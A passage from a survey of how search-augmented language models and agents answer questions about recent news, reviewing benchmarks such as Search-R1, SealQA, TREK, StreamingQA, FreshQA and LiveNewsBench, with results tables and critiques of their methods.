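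Neither algorithm needs anyone to label a good query. A query that often leads to correct answers becomes more likely over many attempts. To keep the model from changing too much, the full objective is

average reward − β × (distance between the trained and original models)

The distance measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Retrieved text causes a complication. An attempt contains both the model's own writing and the passages that the search engine returned. If training adjusted the probabilities of all these tokens, the model would also learn to reproduce passages it never had to write. Jin and colleagues therefore gave each token t a marker, I_t, which is 1 for the model's own tokens and 0 for retrieved ones:

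training signal = Σ (I_t × signal for token t) / Σ I_t

The retrieved passages still influence what the model writes next, but training doesn't reward or punish the model for their wording. With this masking, the 7-billion-parameter model's average exact-match score on seven question sets was 43.1%, compared with 34.3% without it.

### How much the extra searches add

Three of the seven sets consist mostly of questions that need one fact, while the other four need several. These are the average scores for the 7-billion-weight models on each group:

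| Method | One fact | Several facts | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, no extra training | 22.7% | 14.6% | 18.1% |
| Closed-book, reinforcement learning | 34.6% | 22.4% | 27.6% |
| One retrieval, no extra training | 44.2% | 20.0% | 30.4% |
| Search loop by prompting only (Search-o1) | 24.2% | 17.9% | 20.6% |
| Search loop with reinforcement learning (Search-R1) | 52.5% | 36.1% | 43.1% |

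Search-R1 scored 12.7 points higher than a single retrieval overall. Its lead was about 8 points on questions that need one fact and 16 on those that need several, as expected if later searches help. Without training, the search loop did worse than a single retrieval, so a model this small apparently had to be trained to use the loop well.

However, the comparison overstates the value of the extra searches, because the single-retrieval model had no training on these kinds of questions. Reinforcement learning without search raised the closed-book average by 9.5 points, perhaps partly by teaching the model to give the short answers that exact match requires. A better control would be a model with the same training but only one search per question. The gain was also smaller for the 3-billion-weight models, at 5.5 points.

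*ReSearch* (2025) introduced a similar method at about the same time as Search-R1. Search-R1 became a standard point of comparison, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) still uses the 3-billion-parameter version as the baseline for a newer agent. But Jin and colleagues had Search-R1 search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so their results don't show how well such agents answer questions about current events.

### Agents on events from the past 90 days

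*LiveBrowseComp* tests much larger agents on recent facts. It contains 335 questions, each with at least one clue that depends on information from the 90 days before the researchers built the set. They left out famous events and kept only questions that none of three people could solve within 30 minutes. All the models scored below 2% without search. With search, 11 models from early 2026 or earlier scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest.

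The same agents scored between 51% and 77% on BrowseComp, an older set of hard web searches. They more likely did better on it because they already knew many of the answers and used the web to confirm them than because the questions were easier. People solved 30% of the older questions and 31% of the recent ones. On a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, agents based more than half of their queries on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search returned supporting evidence, the four models examined used it within the next three steps less than a third of the time.

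In another experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported the answer. Six models, given four attempts at each question, got an average of 26.1% of questions right at least once from memory, but only 6.2% with search. The paper treats this as evidence that fruitless searches lead agents away from correct answers. Some of the drop could also be reasonable caution, because an agent that finds no support for its guess should perhaps withhold it. Either way, agents' habit of basing searches on what they remember is a problem for news, since the model's first guess is likely to be out of date.

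### Where the loop breaks

The simplest failure is an action that the software can't carry out. Zhang and colleagues found badly formatted actions in 44% of one model's attempts but only 0.5% of attempts by the most reliable models. An action can also have the right format but use the wrong tool. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that sent a page's address to the search engine instead of opening the page. Search-R1 responds to an invalid action with an error message so that the model can try again, which uses up one step.

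Agents can also stop searching too early. *SciExplore* (2026) describes an agent that looked for a rare genetic finding, saw no match on the first page of results and concluded that no evidence existed, without trying other wording. An agent that made the same mistake on a news question would claim that an event didn't happen just because its query was badly worded.

Agents that search more find more evidence, but they can still answer incorrectly. *SearchAuditor* (2026) compared failed attempts by eight agents. Agents that searched little never found the decisive evidence in about 30% of their failures, compared with 16% to 19% for those that searched most. Missing evidence explained only 22.8% of all failures. In most of the others, the agent mishandled what it had found, for example by overlooking one of the question's conditions. After the decisive mistake, agents made an average of 16.7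 more searches or other tool calls without correcting it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents also keep querying a source after judging it useless.

*SAAS* (2026) describes a training method that compares a model's attempts with and without search, and penalises searching when the model could have answered unaided. This saves time on settled facts but could harm answers about news. For example, a model that learns to name a prime minister from memory may keep doing so after an election has changed the answer.

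Models can also put the wrong date in a query. A model whose training text ended in 2025 may add "2025" to a search for this year's budget, and the search engine will then return last year's. Developers usually guard against this by stating today's date in the prompt, as *TSRL* does. The prompt in *EcoGEO* (2026) also gives the current year and tells the model not to let prior knowledge shape the search. These instructions show that developers expect the problem, but they don't show how often it occurs. A model can get the date wrong even when the question states it. In a test from *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), OpenAI's Operator agent looked for cars from 2001 to 2012 when the task specified 2004 to 2012. Date filters in commercial search services such as Brave can also be unreliable, so *FutureSim* (2026), which lets agents set a start and end date for each news search, uses its own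 archive instead.

Finally, agents often answer from the snippets on the results page without opening the article. All 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested with their own agent software searched more often than they visited pages. GPT-4.1 averaged 1.7 searches and 0.6 visits per question. Skipping the page saves time, and a snippet is enough if it contains the whole fact. But "the prime minister pledged to spend 2.5% of GDP on defence" could refer to either Sunak or Starmer, and the name, the deadline and any later correction may appear only in the full article.

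## Choosing among reports from different dates

An agent that reads every article in full may still find conflicting reports. Publishers rarely take old articles down, so a search for Britain's defence spending target can return both Sunak's promise and Starmer's.

Search engines don't reliably put the current report first. In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used BM25 to search current and earlier versions of Wikipedia articles. The top five results included a document with the outdated answer for 88.4% of questions and one with the current answer for 87.1%. Lowering the scores of older documents reduced these figures to 49.5% and 70.2%. Date-aware ranking therefore loses some correct documents and still leaves the reader model with many outdated ones.

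### Why the newest page can be wrong

Suppose that on 1 December someone asks which film has earned the most money worldwide this year, and a search returns four pages:

| Date on the page | What it reports | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Film A leads worldwide | Out of date |
| 20 November | Film B leads worldwide | None |
| 28 November | Film C leads in the United States | Covers one country |
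| 30 November | Film A leads worldwide | The March article, republished with a new date |

The correct answer is Film B, but a system that relies on the newest page will answer Film A. If it detects that this page is a republished article and uses the next newest page, it will answer Film C.

The system must first work out which date the question is about. In this example, that date is 1 December, but for "Which film was leading in mid-March?" the March article would be the best source. The system must then date the information on each page, which may be older than the date at the top. Next, it discards any report that a later one has superseded. The article of 20 November supersedes the one from March because both are about worldwide earnings. The article of 28 November supersedes neither, because it is about earnings in the United States. Finally, the system reconciles the remaining reports.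 Films B and C can both be leading, one worldwide and one in the United States. If two reports still conflict, the system must judge which source is more reliable or tell the user that the sources disagree.

### Early tests with dated questions

Chen, Wang and Wang (2021), in *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions*, tested whether a reader could match a date in a question to a period described in a text. They took facts with start and end dates from Wikidata, paid people to check about 5,000 of them against Wikipedia, and generated questions from templates. Their dataset, TimeQA, has about 20,000 easy questions and 20,000 hard ones. The easy questions use dates on which something began or ended, which the article often states. The hard ones use dates in between. For example, a reader asked which team LeBron James played for in 2007 has to infer the answer from the entry "Cleveland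 Cavaliers (2003–2010)", which is the only evidence.

Given the right article, Fusion-in-Decoder scored 60.5% on the easy questions and 46.8% on the hard ones, while people scored 89.0% and 87.0%. Chen and colleagues also took questions that the model had answered correctly and moved the date to another point in the same period, which should not have changed the answer. The model gave the same answer only 66% of the time. In a harder test, BM25 searched all of Wikipedia for the passage and another reader, BigBird, answered from it. This system got about 14% of the easy questions and 11% of the hard ones right.

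One type of error in TimeQA that is especially relevant to news arises because texts often say when something started but not when it ended. A 2017 report that a player has joined a team cannot mention that he will leave in 2019. The system has to infer his departure from a later report that another team has signed him, using the fact that he cannot play for both at once.

In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) studied questions that leave the date or place unstated. The answer to "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. They estimate that 16.5% of the questions in Natural Questions have answers that depend on when or where someone asks them.

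They then tested whether a newer archive is enough to keep a system up to date. The system used DPR models trained on answers from around 2018. Replacing its 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one from February 2021 raised accuracy on questions whose answers had changed from 7.2% to only 11.5%. Accuracy was about 15 points higher, at 26.6%, on questions whose answers had stayed the same. This result is much less encouraging than that of Lewis and colleagues, who found that a new index was enough to update most answers about world leaders. Some of the 15-point gap may exist because the changed questions are harder. But the documents were not the only problem, since further training on newer answers raised accuracy on the changed questions to 17.2% with the same archive.

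The models also tended to answer as if the user were American. When a question depended on the country but didn't name one, the retrieval system gave the correct answer for the United States 23.8% of the time, and for places that rarely appear in the dataset 2.9% of the time. A system therefore needs the user's country as well as the date to answer a question such as which vaccine "our government" authorised first.

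### An outdated passage beside the current one

Ouyang and colleagues measured how much harm a single outdated passage does. Their software compares monthly copies of Wikipedia, starting in June 2024, and picks out sentences in which a fact has changed. A language model then writes a question with a current and an outdated answer. For example, the answer to a question about the basketball player Russell Westbrook's team changed in 2024 from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets. The dataset has 96,124 questions, and the experiments used a sample of 10,000.

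Each correct answer scored 1, each admission of not knowing scored 0, and each wrong or misleading answer scored −1. These are the average scores, multiplied by 100, when the reader received the current passage and one other:

| Model | With an irrelevant passage | With an outdated passage, sorted by relevance | Outdated, newest first | Outdated, newest last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.1 | 73.0 | 83.9 | 61.0 |
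| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.7 | 50.9 | 55.6 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.3 | 33.9 | 7.8 | 61.5 |

The irrelevant passages did little harm, though all were on topics similar to the question's. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.0 with six irrelevant passages, but 63.9 when an outdated passage replaced one of them. The prompt included today's date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the latest information.

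The best date order for the passages depends on the model, so sorting them by date is not a general solution. The Llama models did better with the newest passage first, while Qwen did far better with it last.

Outdated text could also be worse than no useful text. The models often gave a confident wrong answer when the search found only the outdated passage, but often replied that they didn't know when it found neither that passage nor the current one.

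The researchers also asked the models directly whether each passage was current. When Llama 3.1 70B judged both passages correctly, it answered 93.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 24.7% when it misjudged both. Misjudging whether passages were current therefore seems to explain many of the errors, although some questions may have been harder to answer and also had passages that were harder to judge.

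These are fairly small models from 2024. The test is also somewhat artificial, because the outdated passage is an earlier version of the same Wikipedia article and closely resembles the current one. Old and new news reports usually differ in wording and often come from different outlets, which gives a model more clues.

### Questions chosen for their misleading search results

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used real web searches. Researchers wrote questions for which Google returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. One asks for the most recent award that the computer scientists Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together for their work on neural networks. The answer was the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, but most results were about their more famous 2018 Turing Award.

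The main set, Seal-0, has 111 questions that several models, including GPT-4.1, failed in all 10 to 15 attempts, so those models score near zero by design. A broader set of 254 questions, Seal-Hard, adds others that narrowly missed this standard. GPT-5, which came out after the dataset, scored 15.3% on Seal-0 without search and 43.2% with it. On Seal-Hard, it scored 37.8% without search and 63.8% with it. Pham and colleagues warn that GPT-5 could have seen the published questions in training or while searching.

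Search made some models less accurate. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 22.4% to 11.0% on Seal-Hard when its prompt included Google results. Nearly all of the loss was on questions whose answers never change or change slowly. Its score fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, but rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%, on those whose answers change fast. The search results evidently led the model to give wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly without them.

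The questions are hard for people too. Five researchers tried 50 of them, with unlimited use of Google and up to 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8%, and the best scored 64.0%.

In the long-context part, LongSeal, the model receives one document that supports the correct answer, mixed with 12, 20 or 30 that look relevant but don't help. When the supporting document came first, GPT-4.1 mini scored 32.7% with 12 unhelpful documents, 29.9% with 20 and 29.5% with 30. The older GPT-4o mini scored 24.0%, 6.3% and 3.9%. Changing the supporting document's position made no consistent difference, unlike in *Lost in the Middle*.

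Distraction explains only part of these low scores. When the researchers removed all the unhelpful documents, GPT-4.1 still answered only 48.0% of the questions correctly. Many questions require counting, calculation or reading a table, so a model can fail even with the right page and no conflicting evidence.

### Locating the error

A final score doesn't show whether the search failed or the model misused what it found. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, developed a set of tests called TREK to separate these failures. They used 144 questions about changing facts, including 64 from Seal-Hard and 49 from FreshQA, an older collection of questions about current facts. These are the results for five of their 13 models:

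| Model | Closed-book | With search | Search gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 30.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 22.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% | 23.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% | 2.1 |

GPT-5.4's closed-book score is high partly because its training data, which runs to 31 August 2025, already covers many of the questions. Only 21 of the 144 questions refer to 2026. Gemma, an open model from Google, gained almost nothing from search. The search service, Tavily, can't be the reason, because Qwen gained 23.6 points with it.

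The choice of search service did matter for GPT-5.4. It scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool, 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. The last two scores were lower than its score without any search.

To diagnose a wrong answer, Hu and colleagues first check whether the search returned the pages that contain the answer, or others with the same information. If it didn't, a language model judges whether the search queries were reasonable. In either case, the researchers then rerun the question with only the right pages. If the model being tested now answers correctly, they run it once more with the right pages and everything it originally retrieved.

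| Failure | How the tests identify it |
|---|---|
| Poor query | The evidence is missing, and the queries did not properly ask for it |
| Failed search | The evidence is missing, although the queries were reasonable |
| Misreading | The model answers wrongly even with only the right pages |
| Distraction | The model answers correctly from the right pages, but wrongly once the others are added |

A wrong answer can involve both a search failure and a reading failure. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the reviewed failures involved misreading or distraction, and 27.8% involved a poor query or failed search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. In roughly three-quarters of these failures, then, the models had found the information they needed. Most of the reading failures came from distraction, although misreading was more common on the harder questions.

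This is strong evidence that better search alone would not fix these two systems. Two people checked the automatic diagnoses and agreed with nearly all of them. But the sample is small, apparently 18 reviewed failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, judging by the percentages and significance tests. Each rerun also produced only one answer, so some failures labelled as distraction may have been chance errors. The result may not apply to weaker search tools, since GPT-5.4 did badly with two of them.

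### What kind of document misleads a model

Web results change from day to day, so the researchers also built a version of the test with fixed documents. They first examined LongSeal and the dataset from Ouyang and colleagues. In both, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could succeed just by choosing the newest.

The new version has four kinds of distractor documents, which are on the right topic but support a wrong answer. Some are outdated. Others are accurate but answer a slightly different question, and many of these are newer than the correct page. On the question of who has won the most Grammys for Album of the Year, an outdated page reports that the sound engineers Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied at four wins. A 2026 page says that Taylor Swift has the most wins "among artists", which is true but leaves out engineers.

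The other two kinds are deliberately false. Republished documents are old pages with a new date. Fabricated documents are copies of the correct page in which a language model has changed a name or number. Both have invented web addresses, such as "totally-real-news.info", which the researchers either show to the model being tested or hide from it.

Every condition includes the correct pages, and all but the first also have a target of 20 distractors. The filtering columns show a remedy in which the model first selects documents by relevance, date and reliability, then answers from those.

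| Documents added to the correct pages | GPT-5.4 mini | With filtering | Qwen3.8-27B | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | | 70.1% | |
| Outdated | 64.6% | 62.5% | 63.9% | 64.6% |
| Outdated, and answers to similar questions | 55.6% | 52.8% | 61.8% | 58.3% |
| All four kinds, web addresses shown | 43.1% | 57.6% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| All four kinds, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 43.1% | 34.7% | 43.1% |

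Outdated pages alone lowered GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy by about 6 points. Replacing half of them with answers to similar questions lowered it by another 9, even though the prompt told the model to ignore documents that didn't address the question. The number of documents doesn't explain these drops. In a separate test on 64 of the questions, accuracy was about the same with 5 outdated documents as with 20, and the position of the correct page made no significant difference.

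The models relied heavily on dates and web addresses. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, and by 23.6 points when they swapped the web addresses of correct and false documents. Hu and colleagues treat this as a weakness, because the models judged documents more by their dates and addresses than by their content. But a careful person would use the same information, since the text of an old article often gives no sign that it is old.

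The results with false documents are harder to apply to real news. A real misleading site would not use an address like "totally-real-news.info", so the scores with addresses shown are probably too optimistic. With addresses hidden, some sets of documents may contain nothing to show which answer is true. Two people identified the correct answer to all 30 questions they checked, but the researchers acknowledge that some of the others may be impossible to answer.

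### Remedies

When the models could see the web addresses, filtering raised accuracy in the tests with false documents by 14.5 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 15.9 for Qwen. The models seem to recognise dubious sources when asked to assess each document, but often not while answering a question. On the mixture of outdated pages and answers to similar questions, however, filtering reduced both models' accuracy by about 3 points. That mixture contains only real pages and is the closest to an ordinary news search.

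The researchers also tried reranking the documents and keeping the top ten. They multiplied each document's relevance score by

weight = 2^(−(age / 365)²)

where age is the number of days between the document's date and the end of the year in question. A document one year old gets half the weight of a new one, and a document two years old gets a sixteenth. This usually lowered accuracy slightly. The formula gives high weights to new pages that answer a different question and to old pages with false dates, which are exactly the documents that a preference for recent pages cannot handle.

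In a third method, the model extracts a candidate answer and its evidence from every document and then compares them. On the mixture of real pages, this raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 55.6% to 56.9% and lowered Qwen's from 61.8% to 60.4%, a change of two answers out of 144 in each case. None of the three methods clearly helped with the real pages, and Hu and colleagues did not try training a model for this task.

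### Reference answers go out of date too

A test about changing facts needs updating, just as an archive does, or a model that finds the new answer will get no credit for it. When people reviewed the supposed errors in TREK's web-search test, they found that some of the stored answers were wrong. In 76% of these cases, the answer had changed since it was recorded, and in another 10%, the page cited as evidence no longer supported it.

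This could change the scores a lot. GPT-5.4 gave 43 answers that counted as wrong, but the diagnosis seems to cover only 18 of them. Most of the other 25 probably counted as wrong because the stored answer or the marking was faulty, though a few may have been errors that did not recur in the reruns. If all 25 questions were faulty, excluding them would raise GPT-5.4's score from 70% (101 of 144) to 85% (101 of 119).

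Pham and colleagues record when each answer last changed and when someone should next check it, and they have promised regular updates. Ouyang and colleagues update their answers automatically from each month's copy of Wikipedia. This takes far less work, but an answer can be wrong for weeks if the fact changes just after the monthly copy.

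## How much retrieval raises accuracy on fresh news questions

The difference in accuracy with and without search measures what retrieval adds only if everything except the retrieved text stays the same, including the model and the questions. The questions should also be about events after the model's training cutoff, because retrieval can't improve answers that the model already gets right. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly without retrieval can gain at most 30 percentage points.

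### Why older tests mislead

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training text. Sometimes this happens because a published test leaks. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) notes that answers to BrowseComp have turned up in public data, and the agents in *LiveBrowseComp* answered up to 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions without any tools. News questions can be contaminated without a leak, because newspapers publish the answers and developers train the next model on newspapers.

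*NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model with a reported cutoff of December 2023, on multiple-choice questions from weekly news quizzes, without giving it any articles. The model did better on older quizzes, and its accuracy dropped sharply for quizzes from around March 2023, months before the reported cutoff. Even on later news, its accuracy stayed above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because common sense rules out some of the options.

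The same thing has happened to FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts from 2023. Zhang and colleagues tested recent models without internet access on FreshQA, on Seal-Hard and on their own LiveNewsBench, which uses news from late 2025:

| Model, without search | FreshQA | FreshQA, fast-changing answers only | Seal-Hard | LiveNewsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3% | 46.8% | 46.5% | 20.5% |
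| GPT-5.2 | 72.2% | 47.4% | 31.9% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 42.9% | 23.2% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7% | 34.4% | 26.8% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 61.0% | 40.9% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

Search can add at most 26 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score on FreshQA, but up to almost 80 on LiveNewsBench. A small gain on FreshQA would therefore not be evidence that search is unimportant for news.

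Closed-book scores stay above zero even on new events, because some new facts are easy to guess. In a test from *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) on facts that changed after the models' cutoffs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without search.

### StreamingQA: updating the archive or the model

In *StreamingQA*, Liška, Kočiský and colleagues (2022) controlled which news their models had seen. They used about 11 million English news articles from 2007 to 2020 and gave every question a date on which someone might have asked it. About half of the test questions are about articles from the month before that date, and the rest can be about articles from as far back as 2007. People wrote 8,758 of the test questions, and a language model generated another 27,620.

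The researchers trained a language model on news up to the end of 2019 and asked it questions dated 2020. They then compared two ways of bringing it up to date: retraining it on the 2020 articles, or leaving it alone and adding those articles to a searchable archive. These are the F1 scores on questions about recent events:

| System | Questions written by people | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
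| Closed-book, trained on news to 2019 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Closed-book, retrained with 2020 news | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| RAG with the 2019 model, archive to 2020 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) with a 2019 model, archive to 2020 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| FiD, reader also trained further on 2020 news | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| FiD with a 2019 model, given the right article | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Person, given the right article | 0.74 | 0.77 |

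The closed-book model from 2019 and RAG use the same language model, so comparing them is fair. Retrieval raised F1 by 0.12 on human-written questions and by 0.16 on generated ones, more than twice as much as retraining did. FiD's higher scores also reflect a different language model and 64 retrieved passages instead of 20.

Retrieval needs a current archive to work. On the generated questions, FiD scored 0.34 when its archive ended in the quarter before the question and 0.57 when it included that quarter, with no further training. Also training the reader on the new articles raised the score slightly more. Liška and colleagues found that updating the language model helps most with names that are often in the news. The retriever does worse on these names, presumably because so many articles mention them, while the language model's training data includes them often enough for it to learn about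 them.

Adding dates to the retriever's input cut the median time gap between the articles it found and the right one from 1,101 days to 41. It also raised the share of recent questions for which the right passage was among the top 20 from 43% to 57%.

These models were small by today's standards. Li and colleagues point out that StreamingQA has had no updates since its publication. Any current model has trained on text from after 2020, so the dataset can no longer measure how much retrieval helps with events that were not in a model's training data.

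### RealTime QA: a new quiz every week

*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) tested systems as the news came out, whereas StreamingQA simulated the passage of time. Every Saturday at 3 a.m. GMT, the team published about 30 multiple-choice questions from the news quizzes of CNN, *USA Today* and *The Week*. At the same time, their software searched the three outlets' websites through Google and gave GPT-3 the date, title and first two paragraphs of each of the top five articles.

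This produced 1,470 questions between June 2022 and June 2023. The table also includes a version in which "none of the above" replaces one of the options, and another in which GPT-3 writes its own answer.

| What GPT-3 received | Multiple choice | With "none of the above" | Written answer (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 44.9% | 34.1% | 15.3% |
| Five passages from Wikipedia, December 2018 | 43.9% | 35.8% | 13.3% |
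| Five news articles from Google | 66.5% | 58.4% | 34.6% |

The news articles raised accuracy by about 22 points on the multiple-choice questions and 19 on the written answers. The old copy of Wikipedia brought no clear benefit, so the gain came from fresh text, not just more text. Kasai and colleagues scored 96.7% on 300 of the questions using Google, so most of the answers were easy to find. About one question in ten needs no recent news. For example, the week Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, one question was about the year it first appeared.

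When the search failed, GPT-3 tended to give an outdated answer. One question from 8 July 2022 asks which head of state had announced his resignation that week. The quiz's answer is Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, although he was head of government, not head of state. The search returned reports from August 2021 that Andrew Cuomo would resign as governor of New York, and GPT-3 answered "Andrew Cuomo". The prompt included the dates of the question and of each article, which were enough to show the 11-month gap.

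The researchers checked the written answers from the first six weeks by hand. They judged that 52% were correct, 34% were wrong because retrieval failed, and 13% were wrong because the model misread the evidence. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually had the evidence when they answered wrongly. The two studies used different questions, but better search has probably removed many of the simpler failures.

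### FreshQA and FreshPrompt

RealTime QA gets new questions every week. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) instead used a fixed set of 600 questions and promised to update the answers. They also designed FreshPrompt, a simple way of adding search results to a prompt. It sends the user's question unchanged to Google and collects short extracts from the results, including Google's answer box and related questions. It labels each extract with its source and date, sorts them from oldest to newest and gives GPT-4 the last ten. Five worked examples at the start of the prompt show how to reason from such extracts to an up-to-date answer.

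The test set had 125 questions of each of four types. These are GPT-4's results from 26 April 2023:

| Type of answer | Example | GPT-4 alone | With FreshPrompt | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | Which breed of dog did Queen Elizabeth II famously keep? | 64.3% | 94.4% | 30.1 |
| Changes over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? | 4.0% | 77.6% | 73.6 |
| Changes within a year | Which game won the latest Spiel des Jahres award? | 12.0% | 59.2% | 47.2 |
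| Question has a false premise | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? | 33.9% | 71.0% | 37.1 |
| All | | 28.6% | 75.6% | 47.0 |

(Djokovic never played in that tournament, because of his vaccination status.)

The gain depends on how strictly answers are graded. These scores use a strict rule that marks an answer wrong if it contains any false or outdated detail. If only the main answer has to be right, GPT-4 scores 46.4% alone and 77.8% with FreshPrompt, and the gain shrinks from 47 points to 31. GPT-4's answers often included a warning that its knowledge ended in September 2021, and under the strict rule these answers counted as correct only if the fact had evidently not changed. This may be why GPT-4 scored even lower on questions with slow-changing answers than on those with fast-changing ones.

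Retrieval may also not explain the whole gain, because FreshPrompt includes worked examples, while GPT-4 alone apparently received only the question. Without any search, such examples raised the strict score of PaLM, a large Google model, by 36 points on questions about events before 2022. But when Vu and colleagues kept the five examples and varied the number of extracts, GPT-4 scored 61.4% with one extract, 70.6% with five, 75.6% with ten and 77.6% with fifteen. At least 16 points of the gain must therefore come from retrieved text.

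Telling GPT-3.5 to check whether the question was valid raised its accuracy on false-premise questions from 36.3% to 59.7%, but lowered its overall accuracy from 56.0% to 35.2%. GPT-4 lost almost no overall accuracy when given the same instruction.

Models can answer some questions in a fixed set correctly by luck as well as from memory. *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was again the latest winner when Vu and colleagues wrote their paper, so a model trained in 2021 could name it correctly without knowing about the second award.

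### How LiveNewsBench makes its questions

LiveNewsBench avoids these problems by replacing its questions. Zhang and colleagues plan a new release every quarter and estimate that building the first one cost $700.

The process begins with Wikipedia's daily list of major news events. GPT-4.1 turns each event's summary into a query for the Brave search engine, which looks for articles from about 100 reputable outlets, published between 3 days before the event and 11 days after it. GPT-4.1 then removes irrelevant articles, leaving an average of 5.3 per event. GPT-5.1 reads these and writes a question that needs facts from more than one article and has a short answer that won't change. It then answers the question again from the same articles, and the software discards the question if the two answers differ. In the last automatic step, GPT-5.1 checks each question against a reworded version of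 the rules.

One of the researchers reviewed the remaining questions and rejected about 15% of them, stopping after approving 200 from November and December 2025. An outside researcher independently checked 100 of the decisions and agreed with 92%. The review seems to have had little effect on scores. On the full test set of 340 questions, most of the six models scored within a few points of their results on the reviewed set, and the largest difference was 5.1 points.

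All the models run in the same agent software. Each can make up to five searches, each returning ten results with short extracts, and can open up to five pages in full. GPT-4.1 grades the answers.

### Search gains and search limits

The next table combines the closed-book scores with those for different limits on the number of searches. Five is the standard limit.

| Model | No search | 1 search | 3 searches | 5 searches | 7 searches |
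|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 48.5% | 80.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 12.0% | 20.0% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 53.5% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 62.5% | 72.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0% | 62.5% | 69.0% | 72.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 29.5% | 70.0% | 60.5% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 22.0% | 48.0% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
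| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 7.5% | 47.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 6.0% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 29.5% |

DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B both scored 10.0% without search. With five searches, DeepSeek gained 74.5 points and GPT-OSS only 17. The difference must come from how they search and read, not from what they knew beforehand. Kimi's problem was partly that it often formatted its actions incorrectly. GPT-OSS's small gain is harder to explain, because it made almost as many searches per question as Claude (2.7 against 2.9) and opened slightly more pages.

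Most models improved greatly when the limit rose from one search to three. This only partly confirms Zhang and colleagues' view that the questions need several searches. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 each answered 62.5% of the questions with a single search. Several open models scored badly at that limit because they ignored it and tried to search again, which counted as a failure. This probably explains why Kimi and GPT-OSS did worse with one search than with none.

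Some models also did worse when they were allowed more searches. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 82.0% with a limit of five searches to 67.0% with a limit of seven, and GPT-4.1's fell from 72.5% to 66.5%. Gemini 3 Pro's dropped by 9.5 points between limits of three and five, then rose by 14. With 200 questions, chance could easily produce GPT-4.1's 6-point drop, but it is unlikely to produce Claude's 15-point drop, which Zhang and colleagues don't explain. Claude made only 2.9 searches on average when it was allowed five, so allowing two more should rarely have mattered. A technical problem in the seven-search run seems more likely than harm from additional searching.

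The search tool can matter as much as the model. On the same 200 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.0% with Anthropic's own search tool and 82.0% with the researchers' software, gains of 27 and 69 points over its score without search. GPT-5.2 did better with OpenAI's tool (90.0%) than with the researchers' software (74.0%). The companies' tools have their own search limits, and the companies disclose little about how the tools work, so these comparisons don't show why the scores differed.

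### The same test in August 2026

Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) reports a later run with newer models on 1,329 LiveNewsBench questions. Braintrust sells evaluation software, and the article promotes the search service You.com, so its ranking of search products deserves some caution. The comparison between search and no search is more useful here. The events took place from May to December 2025, so they were 8 to 16 months old.

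| Model | No search | With You.com | Gain, events 8–9 months old (points) | Gain, events 14–16 months old (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 2.8% | 79.2% | 80.6 | 71.4 |
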